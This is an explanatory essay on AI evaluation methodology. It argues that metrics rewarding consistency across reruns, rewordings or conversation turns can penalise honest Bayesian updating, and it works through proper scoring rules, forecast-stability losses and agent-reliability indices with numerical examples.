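# Should AI evaluations reward consistency when consistency can penalise honest updating?

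## Proper scoring and the kinds of consistency that evaluations measure

An AI evaluation is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most evaluations of language models, the programs behind chatbots, score whether the answers are right. Many also score whether the answers stay the same when a tester runs the model again, rewords the question, argues with the model or returns at a later date. Testers value this consistency because it is hard to plan around a tool that gives a different answer each time. Weather forecasters and statisticians have long used a different standard, which gives the best average score to people who state what they currently believe. Beliefs should change when new evidence arrives, so the two standards sometimes conflict.

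Suppose a tester asks a model on Monday how likely a bill is to pass by the end of the year, and the model answers 40%. On Thursday the committee that holds the bill approves it, and on Friday the tester tells the model and asks again. The model might repeat 40% or move to 70%. Suppose 70% is right, meaning that seven in ten bills in this position pass. A stability metric that takes 1 minus the gap between the two answers gives 1.0 for repeating and 0.7 for moving. But the average squared error of the Friday answer, where lower is better, is 0.30 for repeating and 0.21 for moving, so an evaluator who looks only at stability will prefer the worse forecast.

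### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast gives an event a number between 0 and 1. The evaluator records the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over all forecasts. A forecast of 0.7 that a bill will pass receives a penalty of 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same forecast receives a penalty of 0.36 or 1.20. This score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

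The first of these scores came out of a practical problem at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat his own formula by announcing only certainties would be "fooling nobody but himself". The formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the modern figure. Ten actual rain forecasts in his paper scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and an unskilled forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

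He was right, and the proof is short. Let q be the forecaster's real belief that the event will happen and p the number the forecaster reports. With probability q the penalty is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p². The expected penalty is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain p, so the report does not affect it. The squared term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Only reporting the belief minimises the expected penalty, and any other report raises it by the square of its distance from the belief.

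The figures below are expected penalties for a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7. The last column is for the linear score, which uses the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

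For a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7, the expected Brier and logarithmic scores are both best at a report of 0.7. Reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad under the Brier score, while the overconfident 0.9 is worse under the logarithmic score. The expected linear score is best at a report of 1.0, although the rule looks just as reasonable. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that rounding to 0 or 1 gives the best expected linear score for every belief other than exactly one half.

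Statisticians call a score proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea to I. J. Good in 1952 and the term, apparently, to Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968. Their definition covers forecasts of any kind of quantity and treats higher scores as better, but is otherwise the same.

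The guarantee applies only to the expected score, and luck can reverse the result on a single question. If the bill fails after all, the model that stuck at 40% loses 0.16 and the model that moved loses 0.49. The guarantee is also relative to the forecaster's own belief, so an honest report of a foolish belief still scores badly, as it should. Jolliffe and Stephenson warn against calling q the "true" probability, since two forecasters can hold different beliefs about the same event.

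Propriety matters even if a language model, unlike a forecaster with a bonus at stake, does not respond to how a tester scores it. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) defends proper scores independently of any wish to influence the forecaster, on the ground that other scores do not evaluate probability forecasts coherently. As the table shows, when events happen 70% of the time, a model that always answers 1.0 gets a better linear score than one that always answers 0.7, even if neither is trying to score well.

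Modifying a proper score can also easily make it improper. Evaluators often restate a Brier score as a percentage improvement over a reference forecast. If they compute the reference from the same sample of outcomes, the restated score is proper only in the limit of a very large sample. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper scores is also proper. However, a bonus for matching one's earlier answer is not a proper score, and adding one can make the report with the best expected score differ from what the forecaster believes.

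### What honest updating means

A proper score settles what to report once the belief is in place. Bayes' rule settles what the belief should be after news. For the bill, it reads

P(passes, given approval) = P(approval, given passes) × P(passes) ÷ P(approval).

Bayes' rule follows from two ways of calculating the chance that the committee approves the bill and the bill also passes. We can multiply the chance of approval by the chance of passage given approval, or multiply the chance of passage by the chance of approval given passage. The two products must be equal, so dividing both by the chance of approval gives the rule for the chance of passage given approval.

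On Monday the model gives the bill a 0.4 chance of passing. Suppose it also assigns a 0.7 chance of committee approval that week if the bill is going to pass, and a 0.2 chance if it is going to fail. The probability of approval followed by passage is then 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the probability of approval followed by failure is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The committee has approved the bill, so only those two cases remain, and the probability of passage is now 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7. Honest updating means reporting 0.7 on Friday. A tester can hold the model to this result even if the model doesn't do the calculation internally.

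How much a belief should change depends on how much more likely the news was in one case than in the other. Here the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, a ratio of 3.5. If the ratio is one, the belief should not change. A user who writes "are you sure?" after both right and wrong answers is applying pressure without providing evidence.

A week without an approval would also have been evidence, and the same arithmetic would have given 0.12 out of 0.60, or 0.2. A forecaster who accepts the Monday assumptions and knows how the week went cannot honestly say 40% on Friday, whatever the committee did.

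### Four things that go by the name of consistency

The simplest kind of consistency is agreement between repeated runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure it for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. They have an agent attempt each task several times, take its success rate s, and score its consistency on that task as (2s − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten gets 0.64. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, because the metric is meant to be independent of accuracy. The agent starts every run with the same information, so the honest answer is the same each time, and disagreement between runs is some kind of error. That error can be small, as when an agent forecasts an election at 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

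Rewording a question should also not change a model's answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested a range of models on multiple-choice questions, each asked in its original form and in five paraphrases, and counted how many different options a model picked across the six versions. Only a minority of models consistently picked the same option. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models failed on paraphrases of questions they had answered correctly, and in many other cases succeeded on a paraphrase after failing on the original.

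That finding is a problem for metrics based on totals. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to wording by dividing accuracy on the paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A model that lost ten tasks under rewording and gained ten others would get a perfect score of 1. *RoParQ* (2025) instead uses the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across variants of a question.

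This assumes that the paraphrase keeps the meaning. "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill become law?" are different questions where a president can veto bills, so a model that answers them differently has not made a mistake.

In a third sense, consistency means that answers to different but logically linked questions fit together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that puts both the Democrats and the Republicans at 60% to win the same presidential election. At most one can win, so a bettor could trade against those numbers and profit whatever happened. The paper uses the size of that guaranteed profit as one of its two measures of inconsistency. Giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation yields about 0.01, which is the paper's threshold for failing a check. Giving them 0.5 and 0.51 yields about a hundredth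 of that. The paper tests ten logical rules of this kind. Honest answers to linked questions may be quite different numbers, but they all rest on the same information and must satisfy the logical relation between the questions.

One of those ten rules, which applies to the bill, requires a forecast to equal the average of two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each condition is. Suppose that on Monday the model put the probability of passage at 0.4, of committee approval this week at 0.4, of passage if the committee approves at 0.7, and of passage if it does not at 0.2. These forecasts satisfy the rule, since 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. They also specify what the model's forecast should be on Friday, once the committee's decision is known. If the model repeats 40% on Friday, it gets a perfect mark for stability but contradicts its Monday forecasts.

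The honest answer may change between dates or conversation turns, because new information can arrive. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a test much like the Monday and Friday case. They matched yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with dated news items to make 1,613 pairs, and asked models for a forecast with and without the news. They then compared each model's shift with the shift in the site's crowd forecast over the same interval. The models often moved in the right direction but by much too little, so a metric that rewarded small movements would have overrated them. All six models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the size of the shortfall may not carry over to the larger, leading models of 2026.

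Yuan and colleagues measure forecasts against the crowd rather than the final outcome because, they argue, scoring against outcomes penalises reasonable uncertainty. It does so on a single question, but over many questions a proper score gives the best average to forecasters who report their uncertainty honestly. The stronger reason for using the crowd is that single outcomes are noisy and provide little evidence of how far one piece of news should have changed anyone's forecast.

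In conversation, the new material comes from the user and may be a document, an argument or mere annoyance. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tracks the share of questions on which a model has kept a target answer through every turn. Once the model switches to another option, it scores zero on that question for all later turns, even if it switches back. This is a sensible way to count errors when the target is correct and the user is pushing a wrong option. The paper also measures how often a model that at first declined to answer later accepts a correct suggestion and, separately, how often it accepts an incorrect one, so it does not treat every change of answer as a failure.

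Counting how often a model switches sides is misleading when the user has a valid point. *FIGS* (2026) applied the counting method of an existing test, SYCON, to 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence and the model should revise its answer. The method recorded a flip, or change of side, in 25 of them. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues more generally that a single flip rate does not distinguish correction from capitulation.

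### Reliability and consistency in forecasters' language

People who test AI systems and people who test forecasts use "reliability" differently. For Rabanser and colleagues, it covers repeatable behaviour, tolerance of rewording and faults, well-judged confidence and limits on harm. Other work on language models often uses it for repeatability alone. *Forecast verification*, an online guide written largely by meteorologists, defines it more narrowly as the average agreement between forecast values and observed values. If rain forecasts are reliable in this sense, it rains on about 30% of the days that had a 30% forecast. Machine-learning researchers call this calibration, and Rabanser and colleagues classify it under "predictability". A forecaster who revises every six hours can still be perfectly calibrated, and an agent that fails the same task ten times out of ten is perfectly repeatable.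 "Repeatability" describes the agent's property well enough, so "reliability" can be kept for calibration.

"Consistency" is the easier of the two terms to misunderstand. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three ways in which a forecast can be good. Quality is how well it matches what happened, value is how much it benefits people making decisions, and consistency is how well it matches the forecaster's own judgement. Consistency in this sense doesn't require a forecast to stay the same. A forecaster whose judgement has gone from 40% to 70%, but who publishes 40% again to avoid looking erratic, is consistent by the usual standard of AI evaluation and inconsistent by Murphy's. Murphy also called the habit of leaving uncertainty out of forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency", in a passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*.

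Consistency in this sense is hard to measure because it requires access to the judgement behind the forecast. Brooks and Doswell (1996), assessing a set of weather forecasts, summarised the three kinds of goodness but said they could not report on this one. Anyone who wants to know what a language model believes, apart from what it prints, has the same problem. A proper score gives the honest answer the best expected score even if the evaluator doesn't know in advance which answer that is, though it doesn't give the evaluator access to the underlying judgement.

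## What a consistency term does to the best report

A reward for agreeing with an earlier answer pulls the best report away from the belief, by an amount that depends on the reward's form and weight. Take a forecaster who previously reported r, now believes p and must choose a new report x. Once the outcome Y turns out to be 1 or 0, the evaluator charges

(x − Y)² + L(x − r)².

The forecaster's loss is the Brier score plus a consistency term with a weight L that the evaluator chooses. A lower loss is better. The best report is p when L is zero and falls between p and r when L is greater than zero.

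### How far the report moves

The expected Brier score is (x − p)² plus a term that the report does not affect, so the task is to make (x − p)² + L(x − r)² as small as possible. The slope of this expression is 2(x − p) + 2L(x − r), which equals zero when

x = (p + Lr) ÷ (1 + L).

The best report is an average of the belief and the old report, with the old report counting L times as much as the belief. The forecaster therefore moves only 1/(1 + L) of the way from the old report to the belief. Suppose the forecaster gave the bill a 40% chance on Monday and, after the committee's approval, believes 70% on Friday. The best Friday report is 60% if L is 0.5 and 50% if L is 2. Someone who sees only that report can't tell that the forecaster believes 70%.

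However large L is, this forecaster always moves a little, because the square of a small move is tiny. If the evaluator asks again and nothing new has happened, the forecaster moves again, so one piece of news produces a string of small revisions in the same direction. With L at 0.5, the reports run 0.77, 0.86, 0.89 and so on towards 0.9, if the forecaster chooses each one without planning for the next.

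Other stability metrics use the absolute gap rather than its square, as the metric in the Monday and Friday example did. The loss is then (x − Y)² + L|x − r|. Suppose p is above r. Raising the report by a small step adds L times the step to the consistency penalty and reduces the expected Brier score by 2(p − x) times the step. Starting from x = r, this lowers the expected loss only if 2(p − r) is greater than L, so the best report is the old one unless the belief has moved by more than L/2. If it has, the best report is L/2 short of the belief.

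This is stubbornness in an exact sense, because a range of evidence has no effect on the report. With L at 0.5, a forecaster who said 0.5 and now believes 0.9 reports 0.65. The remaining gap between report and belief is 0.25, which equals the threshold, so asking again doesn't change the report unless more evidence arrives. The table gives the best report for the same forecaster under both kinds of penalty.

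| Weight L | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Under the absolute penalty with a weight of 1, a forecaster who started at 0.5 does best to keep reporting 0.5, even after becoming certain of the outcome. In the bill example, a weight of 0.6 is enough to keep Friday's forecast at 40%.

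### An honest forecaster against two others

Even if an evaluator uses this loss only to rank models, not to train them, the ranking still depends on L. Suppose the belief starts at 0.5 and news moves it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. The belief moves by 0.4 either way, so the average squared revision is 0.16. Three forecasters start by reporting 0.5. After the news, the honest forecaster reports the new belief, the static forecaster repeats 0.5, and the partial mover reports the value given by the formula for the squared penalty.

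The honest forecaster's expected Brier score in the second period is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the consistency term adds a penalty of 0.16L for the revision. The static forecaster avoids that penalty but has an expected Brier score of 0.25, because ignoring the news adds 0.16 to the 0.09. The partial mover's report falls short of the belief by a fraction L/(1 + L) of the full revision. With the shortfall and the penalty for the smaller revision both included, the partial mover's expected total is 0.09 + 0.16 × L/(1 + L).

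| Weight L | Honest | Static | Partial mover | Partial mover, Brier score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.143 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.197 | 0.161 |

The honest forecaster scores worse than the one who never moves once L exceeds 1, whatever the size of the news. If the average squared revision is V, updating honestly adds LV to the penalty and ignoring the news adds V, so V drops out of the comparison. The honest forecaster also scores worse than the partial mover at every positive L, because the partial mover's added penalty is only LV/(1 + L). At L = 2 the honest forecaster ranks last of the three despite having the best Brier score.

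A forecaster that moves only partway to its new estimate appears to underreact to news, but it is responding correctly to a loss that includes a consistency term. Scotese (1994), in *Forecast Smoothing and the Optimal Under-Utilization of Information at the Federal-Reserve*, suggested something similar about human forecasters with a reputation to protect.

### Distorting the first report

Under the squared penalty, a forecaster who knows that revisions will be penalised still does best to report the opening belief honestly, so only the second report is distorted. If the opening belief is p₁, the opening report is x₁ and the later belief is p₂, the best second report leaves an extra loss of L/(1 + L) × (p₂ − x₁)². An honest forecaster's later belief equals the opening one on average, so the average of (p₂ − x₁)² is the variance of p₂ plus (p₁ − x₁)². The forecaster can't change the variance,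 so the extra loss is smallest on average when x₁ equals p₁, which also gives the best opening Brier score on average.

The result depends on squaring the gap between the two reports. Suppose the penalty is instead 0.2 times the absolute gap, and a forecaster's belief is 0.45 now and will move to 0.9 with probability 0.4 or 0.15 with probability 0.6, which average to 0.45. Slightly lowering the opening report, x₁, brings it closer to 0.15, the likelier later belief, and further from 0.9. This reduces the expected penalty by 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04 per unit. The expected Brier score gets worse at a rate of 2(0.45 − x₁), so lowering the opening report improves the expected total score until the report reaches 0.43.

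A fixed penalty for changing sides has a larger effect, and evaluations that count flips impose something like it. Suppose the same forecaster is penalised 0.04 if the two reports are on opposite sides of 0.5, with a report of exactly 0.5 counting as neither side. If the forecaster honestly opens at 0.45, the chance of crossing is 0.4, so the expected penalty is 0.016. Opening at 0.5 avoids the penalty whatever the second report is, and worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.05² = 0.0025. The forecaster therefore scores better on average by opening at 0.5, despite believing that the event probably won't happen. With the same 40% chance of crossing, this hedge improves the expected score for any opening belief within about 0.13 of 0.5.

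The charge also keeps the best second-period report the same across a range of beliefs. If the forecaster did open at 0.45 and now believes 0.6, crossing 0.5 loses 0.04 points, while stopping at 0.5 loses 0.01. The best report is 0.5 for every belief between 0.5 and 0.7.

For this one forecaster, the absolute penalty lowers the opening report from 0.45 to 0.43, and the crossing charge raises it to 0.5. An evaluator who suspects that a consistency term has distorted a set of forecasts cannot correct them without knowing which term was used.

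### When a penalty is harmless

Some consistency penalties can be added to a proper score at any weight and still leave honest reporting optimal. This holds if the penalty is never negative and is always zero when the reports are honest. Honest reports already have the best expected proper score, and the penalty doesn't lower their score or raise the score of any other reports.

For example, an evaluator can ask for the probability x that a bill passes and the probability y that it fails, and apply a penalty of (x + y − 1)². Honest answers always sum to 1, so even multiplying the penalty by a million would give an honest forecaster no reason to change either answer. But a penalty for changing an answer over time gives an honest forecaster a reason to misreport once news changes their estimate.

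If honest reports incur a penalty, even a small one can make a dishonest report score better, because the expected Brier score is almost flat near the honest report. Shading the report by one percentage point worsens the expected score by 0.0001, and shading it by ten worsens it by 0.01. If the penalty falls at a steady rate as the report moves away from the belief, a small enough step always reduces the penalty by more than it worsens the expected score. Honest reporting is still optimal if the penalty is the same whatever the forecaster says, or if the honest report has the lowest penalty, as the opening report does under the squared penalty.

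The same problem affects measures unrelated to stability. Expected calibration error groups forecasts by their stated probability and averages the gaps between that probability and how often the events happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to an event that then happens, and knows that the next event is impossible. If the forecaster honestly reports 0% for the second event, the only 50% forecast has an outcome of 1, and the calibration error over the pair is 0.25. If the forecaster says 50% again, half of the 50% forecasts come true and the error drops to zero, but the total Brier penalty doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

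*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes the incentive forecasters have to cancel past errors with deliberate new ones, and finds that a measure called U-Calibration gives them a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) stresses that an untruthful measure is a poor guide to forecast quality, and *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) says that no previously known measure was truthful. Honest forecasters incur calibration errors by chance alone, so the zero-penalty rule does not protect them.

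### Stability terms that forecasters add on purpose

In business forecasting, some researchers add a consistency term deliberately, because changing a forecast can force a company to change its plans. Van Belle, Crevits and Verbeke (2023), in *Improving forecast stability using deep learning*, added one to the training loss of N-BEATS, a neural network that predicts the next values of a series such as monthly sales. Caljon, Vercauteren and colleagues (2024), in *Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements in forecast stability*, write the loss as

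(1 − λ) × error + λ × instability,

so λ/(1 − λ) corresponds to L. For each training example the network forecasts the same months twice, from data that end one month apart, and the instability term measures the difference. The network never sees its own earlier forecast. It learns to respond less to the latest month of data. Taken too far, this produces a network that predicts the same constant for everything, which, as Caljon and colleagues point out, is perfectly stable.

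*On Forecast Stability* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs no retraining. It averages any model's new forecast with the last published one, giving the published one a weight w. This is the best-report formula for the squared penalty, with w = L/(1 + L). The weights are equal when L = 1, which is also where the honest and static forecasters tie.

The loss at the start of this section is also close to a published metric. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2026) propose a score that adds a proper accuracy score to λ times a distance between successive forecasts. For a single yes/no event, their formulas for the two parts reduce to (x − Y)² and (x − r)². They set λ to 0.5 in their experiments. At that weight, the best-report formula gives two thirds of the honest revision. They acknowledge that the metric penalises revisions equally whether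 or not they improve accuracy. Their example is a forecaster of winter clothing sales who raises the forecast after a sudden cold spell and is penalised for it.

Ma and colleagues also write that stability matters mainly as a tie-breaker between forecasts of similar accuracy. A weighted sum instead trades accuracy for stability at a fixed rate, whether or not the forecasts are similarly accurate.

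Forecasts of a quantity do sometimes tie on accuracy. In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) simulated demand for a product and gave a shop two forecasters. One made errors that shrank over time but stayed on the same side of the truth. The other made errors of the same sizes, but alternated between too high and too low. Their accuracy was practically identical at every date, but the alternating forecaster's revisions were three times as large. Shops that ordered early earned between 0.8% and 3.5% more with the stable forecaster.

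The example supports using stability to choose between these two forecasters, but neither updates honestly. In both sequences, anyone who has seen one revision can predict the next, so each forecaster leaves a known error uncorrected. This kind of tie also can't arise on a single yes/no question, because the outcome is either 0 or 1, and two probabilities equally far from it are the same probability.

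If a forecast states a range, the range should narrow as the date approaches, even if nothing surprising happens. A consistency term that compares whole distributions also penalises this narrowing. Ma and colleagues list this among the problems they would like to correct. Van Belle and colleagues suggest that it may explain why adding stability made single-number forecasts more accurate in earlier work but did not clearly do the same for probability distributions.

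### How much accuracy stability costs

In tests, rewarding consistency often reduces accuracy only slightly. Caljon and colleagues tested the forecasting model N-BEATS on 48,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. A fairly large fixed weight on stability reduced the size of revisions by 35% and raised error by 0.6%. Varying the weight at random during training, up to a cap, reduced the size of revisions by 17% and lowered error by 0.7%. Another way of setting the weight reduced the size of revisions by 74% but raised error by 21%.

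Van Belle and colleagues traced the trade-off in more detail, using a proper score that extends the Brier score to forecasts of quantities. They used the M4 series and the daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products from the later M5 competition. The table shows how much the revisions shrank for a given worsening of the score.

| Worsening of score | Reduction in revisions, M4 | Reduction in revisions, M5 |
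|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26.1% | 60.4% |
| 1% | 29.9% | 65.0% |
| 2.5% | 44.5% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 86.0% |
| 10% | 68.9% | 91.5% |

The first small loss of accuracy adds a lot of stability, and later losses of the same size add much less, because a proper score is nearly flat near the honest report. If a forecaster shortens every revision by a fraction w, the report differs from the belief by w times the revision, and the expected Brier score rises by w² times the average squared revision. Shortening revisions by a tenth therefore loses a hundredth as much accuracy as not revising at all, and shortening them by half loses a quarter as much.

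How much accuracy is lost by making forecasts more stable therefore depends largely on how much is lost by never revising them. Van Belle and colleagues measured the latter by keeping the first forecast for each date and ignoring all later ones. The score worsened by 29.2% on M4 but only 4.3% on M5, where stability sacrifices little accuracy because recent sales evidently added little to the information the model already had.

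The squared rule is exact only for two reports and a squared score, but it roughly matches the measured results here. When Van Belle and colleagues averaged new and old M4 forecasts with equal weights, revisions shrank by 43%. The rule predicts an accuracy loss of 0.43² × 29.2%, or 5.4%, and the measured loss was 3.9%. On M5, the same averaging halved the revisions, with a predicted loss of 1.1% and a measured loss of 0.6%.

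### When stability improves accuracy

Measured accuracy falls less than the rule predicts, and sometimes it improves. Godahewa and colleagues applied their averaging to a linear regression fitted to all the M5 series together. With a weight of 0.8 on the published forecast, revisions shrank by 75% and error fell by 1.3%. On M4, the same method and weight raised error by 8.6%.

An honest forecaster could never gain accuracy this way. A model can, because its output is not always the best forecast that its data support. Suppose each output equals the honest forecast plus an independent random error, with an average squared size of n. Let V again be the average squared size of the honest revision. If the model gives its previous output a weight w, its average squared distance from the honest forecast is

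w²(V + n) + (1 − w)²n.

When w is zero, the expected squared error is n. If there is any noise, raising w slightly reduces this error, because averaging two outputs cancels some of their random error. The best weight is n/(V + 2n), which is zero when there is no noise and one half when there is noise but no news.

When noise and news are the same size, with n and V both at 0.01, each typically moves the forecast by ten percentage points. The best weight is then one third, which a squared penalty with L = 0.5 produces. The squared distance falls from 0.01 to 0.0067, so the consistency term improves both stability and accuracy. If the noise and the penalty stay the same but news moves the belief by 0.4, as in the earlier example, V is 0.16 and the squared distance rises from 0.01 to 0.023. The term that removed noise in the first case now removes information, because it penalises movement from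 noise and from news alike.

Caljon and colleagues found signs of this overlap during training. At each step they compared the change to the network that would most reduce error with the change that would most reduce instability. For most of the training, the two changes pointed partly in the same direction. They explain that a network with no errors would also have no revisions. The overlap helps while the network still has avoidable errors. A forecaster who already reports the right probability of an uncertain event has no avoidable errors, and can become more stable only by ignoring news.

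Not every reported gain is necessarily due to the stability term. Ma and colleagues trained simple statistical models on 414 hourly series with their combined score, which rewards both stability and accuracy up to 24 hours ahead. They compared these with models fitted only to predict the next hour. For the typical series, forecasts one hour ahead were 3.9% worse, those from the third hour onwards were up to 6% better, and the variance of successive forecasts for the same hour was 16% lower. The gains at longer range may come from the accuracy part of the score alone.

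Averaging a new forecast with old ones works best when the model's revisions are mostly noise, so an evaluator would need to know how much of each revision is noise before choosing how much weight to give the old forecasts. Godahewa and colleagues propose measuring how much new information the latest data add because, they write, "truly new information may render stability less desirable".

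## Agreement between answers based on the same information

If a model answers the same question several times and learns nothing new in between, the differences between its answers are noise. A proper score already penalises noise, so rewarding agreement between such answers does not conflict with honest updating. However, a model can also give consistent answers by repeating a mistake.

### What noise costs

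Suppose five runs of a model give a bill a 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% chance of passing. If the bill passes, the five Brier penalties average 0.095, while the mean forecast, 70%, has a penalty of 0.09. If the bill fails, the two figures are 0.495 and 0.49. The mean forecast's penalty is 0.005 lower either way, which is the variance of the five forecasts, or their average squared distance from the mean.

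The same holds in general. Let q be the probability that the evidence supports, m the model's average answer over many runs, and v the variance of its answers around m. The expected Brier score of a single run is

q(1 − q) + (m − q)² + v.

The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, the second is the error that all the runs share, and v is the noise. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, noise adds 0.01 to the expected score. Averaging five independent runs reduces this to 0.002 but does not change the shared error. If a model's answers average 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.7, the shared error is 0.04, regardless of how many runs are averaged.

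Recent forecasting systems show noise of about this size. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a search tool and tested it on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes/no questions about future events. The Brier score was 0.152 with one run per question, and averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6%, or 0.010. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the variance due to noise, so the variance of a single run must have been about 0.011, a standard deviation of about 0.105.

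Honest answers to the same question are identical, so a penalty for disagreement between runs is harmless in the sense of the previous section. But the penalty acts only on v, so a model can avoid it by giving the same wrong answer every time.

### Repeated runs of an agent

Each run of an agent on a task ends in success or failure, and the variance of the result is s(1 − s), where s is the success rate. The outcome consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, (2s − 1)², equals 1 − 4s(1 − s), so it measures how far the variance between runs falls below its maximum. The table compares this score with the chance that five independent runs all succeed.

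| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | Chance that all five runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If developers improve an agent that always fails until it succeeds half the time, its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.

Rabanser and colleagues applied the measure to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests web browsing, file handling and reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the random sampling of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such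 as rounding differences between computations.

Five runs are a small sample for this measure. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run has a true score of 0, but it would average 0.2 because five results can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck.

Even so, outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but take them in a different order.

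Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy because two agents can be equally accurate but very different to work with. One agent might complete the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time, while another has a 60% chance on each task. Both are 60% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.04. A company can avoid giving the first agent the 40 tasks it fails, but it can't know which customers will get a wrong answer from the second, and two customers with identical refund claims may get different decisions. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect. They also accept that users of a brainstorming tool want variety.

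This is a good reason to report consistency alongside accuracy, but it doesn't justify treating a higher consistency score as an improvement regardless of accuracy. The paper also averages three parts into an overall index, which doesn't include accuracy itself. The first part is consistency of outcomes, actions and costs. The second is robustness, which compares accuracy under rewording and technical faults with accuracy in normal conditions. The third is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's confidence that it has succeeded.

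The index can rank an agent that completes very few tasks above one that usually succeeds. An agent that completes only one task in 100, always the same one, gets a perfect 1 if it takes the same steps and uses the same resources on every run, correctly identifies which task it has completed, and is unaffected by rewording or faults. A second agent succeeds on four runs out of five on every task and honestly reports 80% confidence each time. If it matches the first agent in everything else, its outcome consistency is 0.36, its confidence part is 0.84 and its index is 0.88.

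Including a Brier score doesn't prevent this. A proper score rewards honest confidence when the forecaster can't influence the event. But an agent influences whether it succeeds, and it can predict certain failure as easily as certain success.

A measure called pass^k avoids the problem by counting only repeated success. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks, so an agent that always fails scores zero. On τ-bench, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o succeeded 60% of the time on one attempt and 25% of the time on all eight attempts. The eight-attempt figure would have been below 2% if the model had a 60% chance on every task, and 60% if it always passed the same 60% of tasks. The actual result lies between these, so the model was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

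### Rewording the question

A model's answers can also change when a question is reworded but its meaning stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each task and found that many models were sensitive to them, although most were good at handling deliberate technical faults such as failed tool connections. The newest models were modestly better.

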